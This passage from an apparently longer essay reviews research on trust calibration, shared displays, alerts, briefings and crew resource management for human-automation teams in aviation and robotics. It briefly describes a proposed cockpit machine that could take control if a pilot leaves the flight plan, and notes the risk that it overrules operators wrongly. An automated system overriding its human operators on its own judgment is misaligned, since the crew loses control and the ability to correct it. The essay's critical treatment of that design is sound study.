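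The machine would also evaluate the crew's ideas. A pilot could enter a possible diversion on a "scratch pad" and see the predicted risk, fuel use and arrival time. When the machine made its own suggestion, it would show the alternatives it had considered, giving the crew more to check than a bare recommendation to turn left.

The pilot and the machine would monitor each other. The machine might track the pilot's gaze and heart rate, and might contact air traffic control or even take over if the pilot left the flight plan without a plausible explanation. This again raises the worry that a machine which distrusts its operators may overrule them when it shouldn't.

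Shively and colleagues offer design ideas but don't test them, and they leave open how a machine can get a busy person to listen, which a human colleague can do with a tap on the shoulder. They also hope that people will eventually trust automated teammates in many of the same ways as human ones. That is a doubtful target for accurate trust, since people credit human colleagues with goodwill and common sense that a machine may not have. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) takes a smaller step by treating managing automated systems and pilot monitoring as parts of one job. The FAA's guidance on CRM itself, *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004), is more than 20 years old.

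### Thirty teams and two kinds of training

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested whether a short training session could improve how teams handle a machine colleague. They used the drone simulator described earlier. Sixty participants served as navigators and photographers in 30 teams, and a confederate played the autonomous pilot. In a previous experiment, the best teams had shared information promptly when equipment failed, and had kept trying to get through to the pilot when it malfunctioned. Johnson and colleagues designed a type of training for each habit. Ten teams received each type, and ten received control training:

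- **Coordination training** encouraged participants to share essential information, and the pilot set an example during a 40-minute practice mission. If information was late, it sent or requested it after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60.
- **Trust calibration training** warned participants that the pilot was "still in development", made mistakes and needed persistence. In the practice mission it was slow to answer, and a researcher told them to send their message again because the pilot might be malfunctioning.
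- **Control training** covered only the basic skills.

All the teams then flew the same five 40-minute missions. The first had no failures, and each of the others had two. As in the experiment with 22 teams, some failures were the pilot's and others were equipment failures, which here included a broken message link and blank screens. The table compares each type of training with control training.

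| Measure | Coordination training | Trust calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Information offered per request | Higher (p = 0.030) | No significant difference |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Higher (p = 0.007) | No significant difference |
| "I trusted the pilot", after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Eight questions about the pilot's trustworthiness | No significant difference | No significant difference |
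| Recovery from the pilot's own failures | Better (p = 0.024) | No significant difference |
| Recovery from equipment failures | No significant difference | No significant difference |

#### Communication

The researchers divided the number of messages that offered information by the number that asked for it. Coordination training raised this ratio even though the pilot went back to its normal timing after the practice mission, so the pilot's example seems to have had a lasting effect on the two humans. The efficiency result is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the analysis treated about 1,000 scores for individual targets as independent observations when they came from only 30 teams.

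#### Trust

Participants rated the pilot after the failure-free first mission and again after the last. Teams with calibration training gave similar answers to "I trusted the pilot" both times, and Johnson and colleagues conclude that the warning had prepared them for the failures. But only this one question supports that conclusion, as the longer questionnaire showed no such pattern. The training was meant to work by lowering expectations, yet the researchers report a difference between the groups only after the last mission.

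Steady trust also doesn't show that trust was accurate. Every team faced the same failures, and nobody compared the trust ratings with the pilot's reliability. In the earlier experiment with 22 teams, several of the same researchers described a fall in trust as healthy calibration. Either interpretation could be right, but determining which would require measuring how much trust the pilot warranted.

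#### Recovery

Coordination training helped teams handle the pilot's failures, perhaps because getting through to a confused pilot took prompt, repeated messages. Johnson and colleagues had expected calibration training to help with those failures and coordination training to help with equipment failures, but neither prediction held. Equipment failures required teams to improvise, for example by passing a message through a third member, which they had not practised in either type of training.

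The task may also have given participants too little chance to benefit from accurate trust. Only the pilot could fly the aircraft, so participants who distrusted it could either keep trying or give up. Knowing when to distrust automation should matter more to a crew that can disconnect its autopilot. Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment was small. Each group of ten teams encountered only 30 failures of the pilot in total.

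### Displays and alerts for several people

A shared display can show a crew what its automation is doing at a given moment, which training cannot. Giving every member the same view of the machine's mode and confidence is meant to prevent conflicting beliefs like those on the John S. McCain. Someone still has to read the display aloud and get an answer, because the display isn't enough by itself. The McCain's screens showed which station was in control, and the Asiana pilots had the word HOLD in front of them.

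A shared display can also mislead the whole crew at once, as the GPS positions did on the Royal Majesty. It would help if the display showed where the machine's information comes from and whether an independent source matches it. If the ship's main display had prominently stated that the position was an estimate made without a satellite signal, the officers would have had a reason to look at the Loran-C.

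Alerts raise the question of who should respond. If an alert sounds for everyone, each person may assume that a colleague will deal with it. As an illustration, suppose an officer answers 95% of alerts addressed to them by role, while each of three people answers a general alert only half the time. If they act independently, the chance that anyone answers the general alert is

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

The general alert gets a response less often than an addressed one and interrupts three people instead of one. But the person addressed may be asleep or busy. It would be safer to address the alert to one role, show the others whether that person has responded, and pass the alert on if they haven't.

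Machines can also explain or apologise for their mistakes, but much of the research on this concerns one person with one machine. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* describes a 2022 review with mixed results. Apologies worked better soon after the error, explanations worked less well after severe failures, and no method was consistently best. This research mostly measures whether trust recovers, but a persuasive explanation makes trust less accurate if the machine is still faulty.

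A machine that asks questions may suit crews better. It could ask each member for a judgement before giving its own recommendation, which would keep their opinions independent. The AI devil's advocate described earlier objected only after people had seen the advice.

### Comparing views before and after a trip

Crew members may not realise how far their views of a system differ. A briefing can reveal this if it asks specific questions and everyone answers before hearing the captain. Asking "What will the autothrottle do if you pull the levers back to idle?" is more useful than asking whether people are happy with the automation. Some of Asiana's instructors could not answer a question like that.

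Shively and colleagues recommend another briefing whenever conditions or goals change, and a debrief after the flight. They suggest including the machine through an interface where the crew can enter the weather, alternative airports and any concerns. Either the crew or the machine could call for a new briefing, for instance if the pilot's actions no longer matched the machine's stored plan.

Crews also need the machine's record at a debrief, because without it they may settle on the captain's opinion. Even with a record, one trip rarely settles a disagreement. Suppose two members expect a system to be right 90% of the time and a third expects 60%. If 16 of its 20 recommendations on the next trip are right, the 95% confidence interval for its reliability is 56% to 94%, which includes both estimates. After ten such trips, with 160 of 200 right, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%, and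 both estimates fall outside it.

A company that pooled records from all its crews could reach that point much sooner than any single crew. Pooled records, separated by conditions such as open water and harbour, might also limit the long-term divergence in trust that Renata and Lee found in their simulation.

### Keeping trust sufficient during a mission

Much of the research on trust in robots is about repairing trust after a failure. *Active Trust Management* proposes keeping trust "good enough" for the task throughout a mission, which it calls satisficing. How much trust a team needs depends on the situation. People may trust a robot enough to let it search an empty building but not enough to let it work near civilians, even though their opinion of it has not changed.

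The proposal covers three stages:

1. Before the mission, people answer a questionnaire about their trust, learn how the robots make decisions and where they may fail, and agree on when a person should take control.
2. During the mission, software estimates trust from signs such as how often people intervene, and compares it with what the task requires. If trust is too low, the robot can try to raise it, or people can take over part of the work so that the task requires less trust. If trust is too high, the robot can warn people about its limits.
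3. Afterwards, the team reviews the logs and simulates what might have happened if people or robots had acted differently.

Having a person take over part of the work is the most promising of these responses, because the crew's trust doesn't have to change. Suppose a task requires trust of 0.8, the crew's trust in the robot is 0.7, and the robot is right only 60% of the time. Raising trust to 0.8 would meet the requirement but increase the crew's overestimate from 0.1 to 0.2. If a person took over the hardest part and the requirement fell to 0.6, the crew's existing trust would be enough. The scheme should therefore also track the robot's reliability, and let the robot try to raise trust only when it is reliable enough for the task.

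The signs of low trust could also mislead the software. Under the proposal, an increase in manual overrides could prompt a robot to repair trust, but people may be overriding it because it is wrong. In the earlier crew with trust levels of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4, software looking for low trust would try to reassure the member at 0.4, the only one with a reason to check the machine.

Nobody has tested the scheme as a whole. Its developers have tested one possible sign of trust, which is how closely a person's movements match a robot's. In their experiment, 22 people each searched a large room with two mobile robots, and the researchers deliberately interrupted communication with the robots during the task. Changes in people's trust correlated with this measure for the robot they used most. Some participants were especially frustrated when a robot stayed nearby but did not respond. Each participant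 was the only human in the team, so the experiment doesn't show whether the measure would work in a crew, where people also move in response to one another.

### What the remedies cost

Checking takes attention that crews may not have. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people, each working alone, searched for tornado survivors with either four or eight simulated drones. Participants could inspect each flight path the system suggested, or accept or reject it without looking. The quality of the suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes without notice. Rescue results were significantly worse in the missions with eight drones, but those missions also covered about twice the area. A crew could share this work, but its members would have to spend some of the time saved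 telling each other what they had checked.

False alarms are partly a result of sensible caution. Let c be the cost of interrupting the crew and L the cost of missing a real problem. A warning is worth giving if the probability p that the problem is real satisfies

p × L > c, or p > c / L

If missing a problem is 50 times as harmful as interrupting the crew, the machine should warn them whenever the probability of a problem is above 2%. Of the warnings that barely pass this threshold, 49 in every 50 will be false. Each may be justified, but together they lead people to ignore the system, an effect the formula leaves out. Shively and colleagues suggest that working agreements limit the machine's proposals to cases where the difference in risk or cost is large enough. A higher threshold means fewer interruptions, but also more real problems that the machine doesn't report.

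Checks can also become empty routines. Some airlines have written CRM behaviours into their checklists. Helmreich and colleagues support this, but suspect it may obscure what the behaviours are for. When they asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was that it trained people to work together better, with no mention of catching errors.

Saying "checked" without looking can be worse than not checking at all, because a colleague may depend on the check. Suppose a pilot misses 31% of errors when working alone, but 40% when expecting somebody else to check. If the other pilot says "checked" without looking, the crew misses 40%. Requiring pilots to read out what the display shows, such as "HOLD", makes it harder to answer without looking. But people can still report what they expected to see, like the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared.

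Tests may not reveal lapses in checking, because crews who check carefully in front of an examiner don't necessarily do so on an ordinary flight. Helmreich and colleagues therefore prefer to observe normal flights with no penalty for the crew. On such flights, a significant percentage of pilots did not follow their airlines' training on verifying changes to the automation and flying by hand when busy.
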